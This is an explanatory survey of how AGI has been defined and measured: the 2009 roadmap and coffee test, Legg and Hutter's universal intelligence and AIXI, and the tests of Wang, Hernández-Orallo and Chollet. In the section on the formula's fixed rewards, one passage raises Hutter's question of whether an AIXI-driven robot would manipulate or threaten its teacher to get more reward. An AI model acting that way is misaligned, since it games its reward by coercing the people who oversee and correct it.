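The last condition follows from Gubrud's worry about arms races. He argued that people limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, because even highly motivated engineers get tired, make mistakes and go home. Some people also resist being sent into senseless wars. A state with general machine intelligence could replace them and run a military that obeyed without delay. For this purpose the machine must be able to do people's work, but it need not think as they do. Gubrud also expected that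 machines reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass it, because a trained machine could be copied without another twenty years of schooling.

Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's paper. The term in use today originated separately, as Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title was *Real AI*, which Goertzel knew would annoy people because, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

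Goertzel decided against "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for much the same thing, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is a disparaging name for a program like Deep Blue. Searle had also already given "strong AI" another meaning, to do with whether a program has a mind. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, a single underlying ability that some psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Goertzel never thought the name ideal, because no real system will be completely general. Each will solve some kinds of problem better than others.

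The group was small. Goertzel recalls having to search for enough people who were doing relevant research and willing to contribute a chapter. He and his associates held a workshop near Washington in 2006. IBM dates the book to 2007 and credits it with making the term popular, though Goertzel remembers it appearing in 2005. A regular series of AGI conferences began in Memphis in 2008.

The conferences soon attracted some of the established researchers who had been asking for human-level AI. John Laird of the University of Michigan had spent many years on Soar, a program meant to provide one fixed structure for many kinds of thinking. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (2009), Laird, Wray and colleagues treated breadth as the defining feature of the goal. They accepted that a human-level system would rarely find the best possible answer, but it should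 be able to do many related things with what it knew. If it understood chess, it should be able to play, teach a beginner, comment on somebody else's game and invent a variant. The human mind could inspire the design, but the system did not have to reproduce people's reaction times or errors.

### The roadmap of 2009

In October 2009, members of both groups met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to agree on how to judge their progress. Their report, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), gives the goal as systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans". As a more practical target, they borrowed Nilsson's proposal of a machine that people could teach to do any paid job.

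Adams and colleagues adapted two lists by Laird and Robert Wray. The first describes, in eight points, the world and tasks that an AGI should face. For instance, the surroundings should be complicated and changing, with other agents in them, and the machine should have limited computing power and a long life. The second list sets twelve requirements for the machine itself, including taking on new tasks without reprogramming, keeping beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, knowing something about its own thinking, and learning continuously. By this standard Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was still narrow. Engineers would have had to rebuild much of it for insurance work, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on an employee before each new kind of task.

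One of the twelve requirements, that the machine should "realize a symbol system", is more a theory of how intelligence works than a description of what it achieves. If a neural network could do every job in the economy, its builders would have little reason to care whether it met this requirement. Adams and colleagues admitted that their lists were probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

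They then mapped child development along two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described a child's progress from grasping objects, through language and simple logic, to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical cases. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books. Full human-level intelligence lies at the far corner of the map, and seven milestones mark the route towards it.

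| Milestone | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn games its builders have never seen, using only the picture, sound and controls |
| Preschool | Play, talk and build things as a robot or a simulated character |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass the children's assessments |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, such as a film, or describe a film in words |
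| School | Join a real high-school class as a character on a screen and keep up with the work |
| Coffee | Make a cup of coffee in a stranger's house |
| Employment | Learn any of the jobs that people do for pay |

Some of the individual tasks come from psychology. In one, Sam watches Ben put a red ball in a red box and then leaves the room. While Sam is away, Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The right answer is the red box, so the machine must keep Sam's beliefs separate from the facts.

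The coffee test has become the best known of the seven. It comes from an interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the roadmap's version, the robot knocks, explains itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, and finds the kitchen and whatever equipment is there. It may ask questions but may not have physical help. It must also cope if it has knocked on the wrong door or the householder doesn't want it inside. Adams and colleagues thought that most ten-year-olds could do this reliably after a week of practice in different homes. The test is hard for a robot because it must combine sight, speech, planning and handling when nobody has set up the problem for it.

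They also thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore. Many early researchers made a similar engineering prediction about chess. They expected a champion program to need something like general intelligence, but Deep Blue did not need it. The video-game milestone had a similar weakness. In 2015 a DeepMind program learned 49 Atari games from the picture and the score, but it had to train separately for each game.

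The map follows the order in which children develop, but Adams and colleagues declined to say that machines must follow it too. Neural network researchers tended to begin with perception and movement, while logicians began with language and inference, so a fixed order would have favoured one group. Leaving the order open was wise, because language models could discuss university textbooks before any of them had a body that could pick up a cup.

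The roadmap offers only rough guidance on measuring progress. Its fourteen areas of competence include memory, reasoning, emotion and the use of a body. If a system performed well on tasks covering half of these areas in several of the scenarios, its builders could reasonably claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could claim to be almost there. Adams and colleagues considered a comprehensive and fine-grained measure practically impossible because human intelligence is too varied. The percentages can also mislead, since they give every area the same weight. A system that did well in everything except learning would cover 13 of the 14 areas, or 93%, and would seem to be almost there even though nobody could teach it a new job.

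### Why most researchers stayed away

The difficulty of measuring progress was probably the most defensible reason for ignoring research on human-level AI. A doctoral student who improved a speech recogniser could show that its error rate had fallen, but according to Laird and colleagues, a student who improved a general system often could not tell whether its better behaviour came from the design or from knowledge that somebody had entered beforehand. They cite one notable attempt at a systematic comparison, sponsored by the US Air Force, which tested four designs on a few tasks in a single domain. They admitted that evaluation in their field was weak, and thought that new researchers were put off by how hard the field was to enter.

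Specialisation was also producing results, and the field had promised human-level machines before. Cohen wrote that many researchers considered the Turing test a worthy goal, but many found it easier and more productive to specialise. Others disliked the term "AGI". Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists still avoid it because they consider it undefined and impossible to measure, while others suspect that technology companies like it because it is easy to claim progress towards a vague goal.

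The AGI researchers accepted much of the criticism about measurement and tried to answer it with the roadmap. Adams and colleagues blamed the absence of a common framework more than any technical obstacle, and hoped that people with rival designs would at least work on the same scenarios. They would also have welcomed a contest, but doubted that one could cover the whole roadmap. Its rules would probably have to put some tasks before others, which would appeal to some researchers much more than others, depending on their approach. They also answered the claim that specialised work would eventually add up to general intelligence. A coffee-making robot needs vision, speech and planning to work together, but a laboratory that studies only one of these can leave the problem of combining them to somebody else.

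McCarthy already had a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, though he was writing about concepts in general. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay still climbed it in 1953. McCarthy thought it was a waste of time to try to define an inherently approximate concept precisely. Researchers can indeed choose a direction without knowing exactly where their goal begins. But his argument is less helpful when somebody claims to have only just reached the goal, because the truth of that claim depends on where the boundary is.

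Later developments have partly supported both sides. Today's general systems came mostly from mainstream machine learning, with its benchmarks and measurable errors, and owe little to the designs discussed in Knoxville. But Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its stated aim, and companies with that aim later funded much of the work.

### Which humans, doing what?

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which humans are used for comparison, although the term sounds more definite than "general". The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Portuguese, so if the median adult is the standard, a program that cannot do it either counts as human-level. If the standard is a professional translator, the program has to be very good. The median adult is a useful standard for tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as following a story or making coffee, but means little for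 tasks that take years of training.

Using professionals as the standard raises a different difficulty, because no individual can practise medicine, tune pianos, design bridges and argue a case in court. A machine that did all of these as well as an ordinary practitioner would be human-level compared with humanity as a whole, but its range would make it superhuman compared with any one person. Nilsson's version partly avoids this problem because its test is whether a machine can learn any job. This is closer to what people can do, since a person could have become a doctor or a piano tuner but had time for only one. The machine would still have an advantage because, as Gubrud saw, its owners can train it once for each job and keep all the copies.

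Another question is whether human-level AI needs physical abilities. A paralysed physicist has general intelligence, so a working body can't be necessary for it. But a machine that cannot attempt manual tasks does not match people across everything they do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term came to cover only mental tasks, and then only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Under the narrower definition, a machine could reach AGI without being able to make coffee, and the comparison with people would leave out much of the work they do.

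The roadmap contains a smaller concession of the same kind. In its school milestone, the machine receives the classroom as a set of labelled objects and does not have to recognise speech or gestures. If no equipment can produce the labels, hidden human staff may supply them. This was a sensible way to study reasoning before anyone had solved vision, but it comes close to what McCarthy had complained about, because the staff who label the objects also decide what is worth labelling. If a pupil passes a note under the desk and nobody records it, the machine has no way to infer that it matters.

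Comparisons between people and machines also depend on which tools are allowed. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can with a calculator. A fair test might give the person and the machine the same tools. This is easy with a calculator but harder with a search engine, which may already contain the answer. If the tool is another AI system, the test no longer measures the person's own ability, because a person with a good chatbot may be able to do whatever the chatbot can. Forbidding all tools would test people under conditions they seldom face at work, where they have colleagues, notes and software.

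None of these questions has a single right answer, and the choice should depend on the purpose. A government worried about employment should compare machines with working professionals who have their usual tools. A psychologist interested in how children acquire common sense would find an unaided six-year-old a better comparison. But two people who choose differently can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

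### General without being human-level

A system can be general without being human-level. Cohen's program that plays any two-person strategy game badly has a wide range within its subject but would lose to most people. The reverse is also possible, at least in principle. Suppose engineers write a separate program for each of a thousand existing jobs and add a switch that selects the right one. The result would match people at all thousand jobs but could not begin to learn a new occupation that appeared the following year. Adams and colleagues worried that someone might pass a long list of tests in this way. To prevent this, they relied partly on tasks that require learning, since each separate program would then have to be fairly general itself.

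People are not completely general either. Adams and colleagues describe human intelligence as broad but biased towards the kinds of environment in which it develops. People can recognise a friend's face in poor light, but they are very bad at spotting a pattern spread across ten thousand digits. An intelligence that matched ours would have similar gaps, so it would not handle every possible environment equally well. In his theoretical work, Goertzel defined the generality of an intelligence separately from its degree.

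Human-level ability and generality became linked in ordinary usage largely because people were the only available example of broad intelligence. Gubrud included both in his original definition, and Goertzel and Pennachin's book covered AI with broad abilities at the human level or above. The abstract of the roadmap introduces its subject as "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)". In the full phrase, "human-level" is a condition added to general intelligence. The abbreviation omits the word but still implies the condition, and most later writers have used "AGI" in the same way.

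Meanwhile, Legg, who had suggested the name, was working with Marcus Hutter on a definition that did not mention people. They proposed measuring an agent by how well it would do, on average, across every environment a computer could simulate. Adams and colleagues welcomed the attempt but pointed out that even a perfect mathematical definition of general intelligence would leave the "human-level" part of their goal undefined.

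## Universal intelligence: a definition without a human yardstick

Shane Legg worked on this definition as Marcus Hutter's doctoral student at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano, Switzerland. They first collected some seventy existing definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and professional bodies in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). For their own definition, in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they started from ten that seemed to share an outlook. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances. Others wrote of profiting from experience, solving new problems or dealing effectively with the environment.

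These definitions describe someone who deals with an outside world, can succeed or fail in it, and does not know beforehand everything they will meet. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They proposed this ability as a goal for the field as well as a definition of intelligence. They expected some researchers to object to the definition, but argued in an earlier and shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that even the objectors would surely accept this ability as a central objective for anyone who wants more powerful and useful machines.

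Human intelligence tests could not supply the measure. An IQ score ranks a person within a population, but the population of machines changes every year, and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. A program with separate routines for common IQ questions might also score respectably while being useless for anything else. Animal psychology offered a better model because its tests work without instructions. An experimenter can't explain a task to a rat, so she rewards it with food when it does the right thing, and the rat has to work out what the task is. Legg and Hutter treat every agent this way.

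### The formula

At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of tosses, and a good agent will learn this after a while and switch to guessing two.

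The agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's *universal intelligence*. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided a program can calculate the probabilities. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent would collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

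The remaining term, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, is the weight of the environment. The weights must be unequal because E is infinite, and a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. An examiner who marks 10 as correct is therefore partly testing whether people use Occam's razor.

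K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

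An environment can be complex without being difficult. A simulated city could have elaborate traffic, weather and markets, yet be very easy because the agent would get the maximum reward whatever it did.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A generalist scores 0.5 in all of them. A specialist scores 1 in the second and 0 in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
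|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.4375 | 0.25 |

The generalist scores higher, although it is only half as good as the specialist at the specialist's own task. Legg and Hutter similarly compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner, which keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would play chess very badly, but it would earn a little reward in almost every environment that has any regularity, while Deep Blue would earn none outside chess. The learner therefore has the higher universal intelligence.

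### The agent with the highest score

In 2000, before he and Legg defined this score, Hutter had described the agent that maximises it, which he called AIXI. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its environment. It discards the programs that contradict its observations so far and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, uses these weights to calculate the average total reward, and takes the action with the highest average. It repeats this process after each new observation.

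An AIXI that earns rewards for predicting numbers would therefore answer 10 after seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, because the program for the even numbers is shorter than the one that gives 58. It would still treat the longer program as possible, and if the next number were 58, it would immediately rule out the program for the even numbers. No other agent can have a higher weighted average, but AIXI can still be unlucky in a particular case, like the man killed by the aircraft door in Paris.

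No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine what every program produces, and some programs run forever without producing the next output. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these programs in advance. A computer could keep improving its estimate of AIXI's next action, but there might be no way to tell when the estimate was final. The planning would be impossible in practice anyway. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, there are 10<sup>40</sup> different histories of twenty steps.

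Programmers can approximate AIXI, however. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a program that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games in this way. DeepMind's Atari program did roughly that in 2015, but it used a neural network and owed little to AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, acknowledges that the same is true of most later progress.

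### Human level as a point on a scale

Legg and Hutter's measure extended the idea of the rational agent. It covers every environment and every reward that a computer can generate, so nobody has to choose a particular environment or performance measure. It also takes into account the range of environments in which an agent does well, which the older definition left out. A thermostat is close to perfectly rational in its own room, but its universal intelligence is tiny because it would fail almost everywhere else.

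Legg and Hutter's definition also makes human ability just one point on a scale, with no special significance. The founders of AI and the 2009 roadmap had treated it as the goal. Hutter argues that any threshold between intelligent and unintelligent agents would be arbitrary, since intelligence comes in degrees. A field that adopted this definition as its goal could always make further progress but would never finish, because nobody can build the agent at the top of the scale. Google DeepMind's researchers used the scale this way in 2026, when they described AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum.

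Nobody knows where people would rank on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to exploit the simplest environments easily, but much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They suggested that some learning algorithms might score almost as well as people, or even better. If so, people may be less general than they suppose, or the scale may measure something other than what people mean by intelligence.

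### The coding language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for sorting a list needs one line where another might need twenty. Legg and Hutter knew this and relied partly on a standard theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter, so changing the language changes complexity by at most the interpreter's length. That difference hardly matters for a file of a trillion bits, but the weights in the formula are powers of two, so ten extra bits of complexity divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

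In the example with three environments, a single bit is enough to change which agent wins. Suppose environment A has a complexity of 2 and environment B a complexity of 1 in another language. The generalist still scores 0.4375, but the specialist now scores 0.5 and wins, even though the agents and environments are the same.

Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large they can be when it is not. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one first move leads to full reward forever and the other to none. They then construct a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so an agent's first move determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. If AIXI makes the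 wrong move, the supposedly most intelligent agent scores close to the bottom. They also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum in some language. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

A bad language can also make AIXI perform poorly. Suppose its language gives great weight to a world that punishes it forever if it departs from a certain routine. As long as the routine earns tolerable rewards, AIXI never departs from it, and so never gets evidence that the punishment does not exist. If the task is to predict a string of zeros and ones and the routine is right a third of the time, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

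*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that more exploration can alleviate this second problem. One method is to occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as though it were true. This helps the agent, but the score still depends on the language as much as before. Exploration is also risky, since an agent that tries everything will sooner or later try something disastrous.

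Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural choices for computing the score, but no one has managed to define a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a fair average over all languages, based on how easily each can simulate the others, and proved that no such average exists. Admitting only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language still requires someone to choose the reference language. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the more basic mistake is to assign intelligence to software alone, when its success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the world in which the result is judged.

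This is probably the most damaging objection to the measure. Some comparisons are still meaningful, because an agent that does better than another in every environment will score higher in any language. But most interesting comparisons are less one-sided, and the formula gives no answer to those until someone chooses a language.

### From a definition to a test

Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score even after choosing a language. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that any program could exploit. Nobody can check for every pattern, so people run statistical tests instead. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter therefore argue that it is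 better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

This is a good defence of the definition, but researchers still need a test to measure progress. Legg and Hutter proposed generating many environments at random and averaging an agent's results across them. They also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) developed a practical version that used short random programs as the environments.

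José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had started work on computable tests earlier. In his C-Test of 1998, people or machines complete sequences of letters, as in an IQ test, but a calculation of complexity determines how hard each question is. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series running backwards from a and one running forwards in steps of two, so the next letter is g. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, which makes the answer less sensitive to the coding language. When people took the test, the results were reasonable. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had led to a usable test, but they objected that the C-Test only tests prediction, whereas an agent in the real world also has to act, and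 its actions affect what happens next.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an interactive test that starts with simple environments and moves to more complex ones as the agent succeeds. The examiner can stop it at any time and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence. A trial of a simplified version the next year compared people with a program that used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error, and the two did about equally well. The same program could not have held a conversation or crossed a road, so the trial suggests that performance in small artificial environments is a poor guide to the abilities people usually mean by intelligence.

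Hernández-Orallo later questioned whether a single number was enough. An average does not distinguish an agent that is fairly good at everything from one that is excellent at a few heavily weighted tasks. In work published in 2021, he and his colleagues separated the two by plotting an agent's success rate against task difficulty. *Capability* is the area under the curve. *Generality* depends on how abruptly the curve falls, and is highest for an agent that can do everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it.

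Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty, with ten tasks at each. One system completes every task up to level 5 and none above. Another completes five tasks at every level. Both complete fifty tasks, so they have the same capability, but the first is fully general for its level, while the second is less general because it fails some of the easiest tasks and completes some of the hardest. By this measure, a young child can be more general than a far more capable machine. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty, so the approach gives up some of the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted.

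### Tasks nobody cares about

Most of the environments in the formula are unlike anything people will ever face, and the simplest ones get the most weight. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 10<sup>−301</sup>, and an agent's results at it could not affect the first 300 decimal places of its score. Running a hospital would have far less weight. Legg and Hutter would reply that a measure built around chess or hospitals would not be general, and that any agent with a very high score must be able to cope with most simple and moderately complex environments. Such an agent would certainly be impressive, but an engineer who wants help in a hospital would learn little from the score.

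Genewein and colleagues consider including only tasks that interest people now or will in the future, or giving those tasks more weight. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Either change also requires somebody to decide which tasks interest people, and this brings back the human yardstick that the measure was meant to avoid.

Legg and Hutter claimed that their weights were free of cultural bias because they came from the theory of computation, whereas in an ordinary intelligence test somebody decides how much logic puzzles should count compared with vocabulary. But preferring simple environments is also a decision. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. One could also,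 for example, judge agents by their worst result instead of their average. With the three environments, the generalist would then win in both languages, because the specialist's worst result is zero.

Weighing early rewards against later ones involves a similar choice. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step, while another earns 0.2 per step for the first 80 steps as it explores and 1 per step after that. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 steps the first has 900 and the second 936. Which agent is more intelligent depends on how much one values early rewards. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment, so the environment determines how much early and late rewards are worth and no separate rule is needed.

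The formula also takes the rewards as given, whatever they are for, so it has the fault that Russell found in the standard model, with its fixed objective. Hutter recognised the danger and asked whether a robot controlled by AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. If that worked, it would raise the robot's score.

### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang of Temple University, who has spent decades on a reasoning program called NARS, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019). He thinks a definition should be close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. In his view, a system needs intelligence because it never has enough information or time. He therefore rejects the idea that an agent with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI,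 could be a model of intelligence.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that adaptation in Wang's sense has more to do with effort than with outcome. A system may make the fullest use of what it has and still fail. A doctor with no laboratory and ten minutes per patient may reason superbly but lose patients whom a mediocre hospital would save.

Legg and Hutter had already discussed an earlier version of this definition. They thought that mentioning resources was superfluous if every real system has limited resources anyway, and wrong if somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency is important, but as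 an aim of research rather than part of the meaning of "intelligence".

Another of Wang's arguments does not depend on computing power. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes a system's skill, which is what it can do at a given moment, from the rate at which it improves. For Wang, a program that goes from 20 to 50 on a test in a month has less skill but more intelligence than one that will always score 90. This is a strong argument against judging a machine by a single test, but a weaker one against Legg and Hutter, whose agent enters each environment without knowing what it is and scores higher if it learns quickly. Their score takes account of how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computing.

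Others have looked for a position in between. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts much of his definition but suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Bennett sides with Wang, arguing that a system that adapts well with limited resources will be able to achieve goals in many environments anyway. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality also takes both success and limited resources into account, since it judges a program by its success but compares it only with other programs for the same machine.

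Wang's definition does not put all agents on one scale, a limitation he accepts. He thinks that systems built on very different ideas of intelligence cannot be compared at all. Even when two systems are comparable, he thinks no single test can settle which is more intelligent, because any choice of problems introduces a bias, though each test adds some evidence. He sees some overlap between his view and François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

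## Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. AI researchers had treated each machine victory over people at chess, Go and video games as a step towards general intelligence. Chollet argued that these victories measured only skill, and that a machine can be very skilled with hardly any intelligence. He published a set of puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns.

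### Skill without intelligence

Chollet points out that skill at chess is a sign of broader ability in people but not in machines. Good human players impress us because nobody is born knowing chess, so they must have learned it using abilities that would have served them for many other things. Deep Blue won by short cuts that had little to do with how people think, and what its builders learned was of little use outside similar board games.

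Developers can make a machine as skilled at a task as they like without making it any better at learning, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. If its developers can generate unlimited situations, it will eventually play very well, but it will be useless at any other game. Chollet gave the real example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

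Chollet concludes that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skill. A program that an engineer writes to answer one type of IQ question is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. A fair test must therefore use tasks that neither the machine nor its developers have seen. It must also account for what the machine knew at the start and how much practice it had.

Chollet disagreed with Legg and Hutter about which tasks to include. They wanted a universal scale, but he thinks intelligence always has a limited scope. He compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but would be useless on the surface of Venus. He expects human minds to be general in the same limited way. Human tasks are the only range that researchers can currently define and assess, so he considers it necessary to measure intelligence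 against humans.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the machine to do a particular task. For example, a patient would rather have an experienced surgeon than a novice who learns unusually fast. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet wanted a definition that would point research in a useful direction, and he does not claim that his is the only true one.

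### The formula in words

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. An *intelligent system* practises a task and produces a *skill program*, a frozen set of abilities for that task. The examiner then tests the skill program on new situations. Each task adds this amount to the system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

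The overall figure is the average over all tasks in the chosen scope. A system that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets proportionately less credit.

The last three quantities all refer to the shortest program that could do the task well enough. *Prior knowledge* is the share of that program the system contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant information the system receives in training that it had not already absorbed. If a fast learner understands a lesson after ten examples and a slow one needs a hundred, the extra ninety count only against the slow learner.

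*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had the untrained system and the simplest program that gets every training example right. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fit is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false, but the next point, −0.1, is true. A program that stored the two examples and copied the answer of the nearer one would have been right, although it takes longer to write down. Hutter's AIXI favours the simplest explanation that fits the past, but Chollet thinks that preparing for an uncertain future often requires keeping information that has not yet been useful.

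Suppose two programs learn a new card game and both end up winning 60% of their games. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, but one has used 0.15 of experience and the other 0.9. If we leave out the value and skill terms, which are the same for both, Chollet's formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. The quick learner gets 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.15) = 2, and the slow learner gets 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The quick learner is therefore four times as intelligent on this task by Chollet's formula, even though their win rates are equal. A program that started with the winning strategy built in would also score lower.

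Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. The main formula leaves out computing time, energy and risk, although Chollet suggests that others could add them. For practical use, he recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge by how much experience they need to reach a fixed level of skill.

### From coloured grids to games

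Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, of which he kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to work out the size of the output grid and fill in every square correctly.

In one puzzle, the input contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and then bounces off. Most people see this quickly, although nobody has told them that the coloured squares form a line, that the line is moving or that red things are solid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, the assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from birth or soon after.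 The puzzles involve no words or facts from school.

When Chollet published the puzzles, he knew of no machine-learning method that could make much progress on them. The best program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. By then ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to run the contests, had concluded that a large share of the original puzzles gave little information about general intelligence, because programs could solve them by brute-force search.

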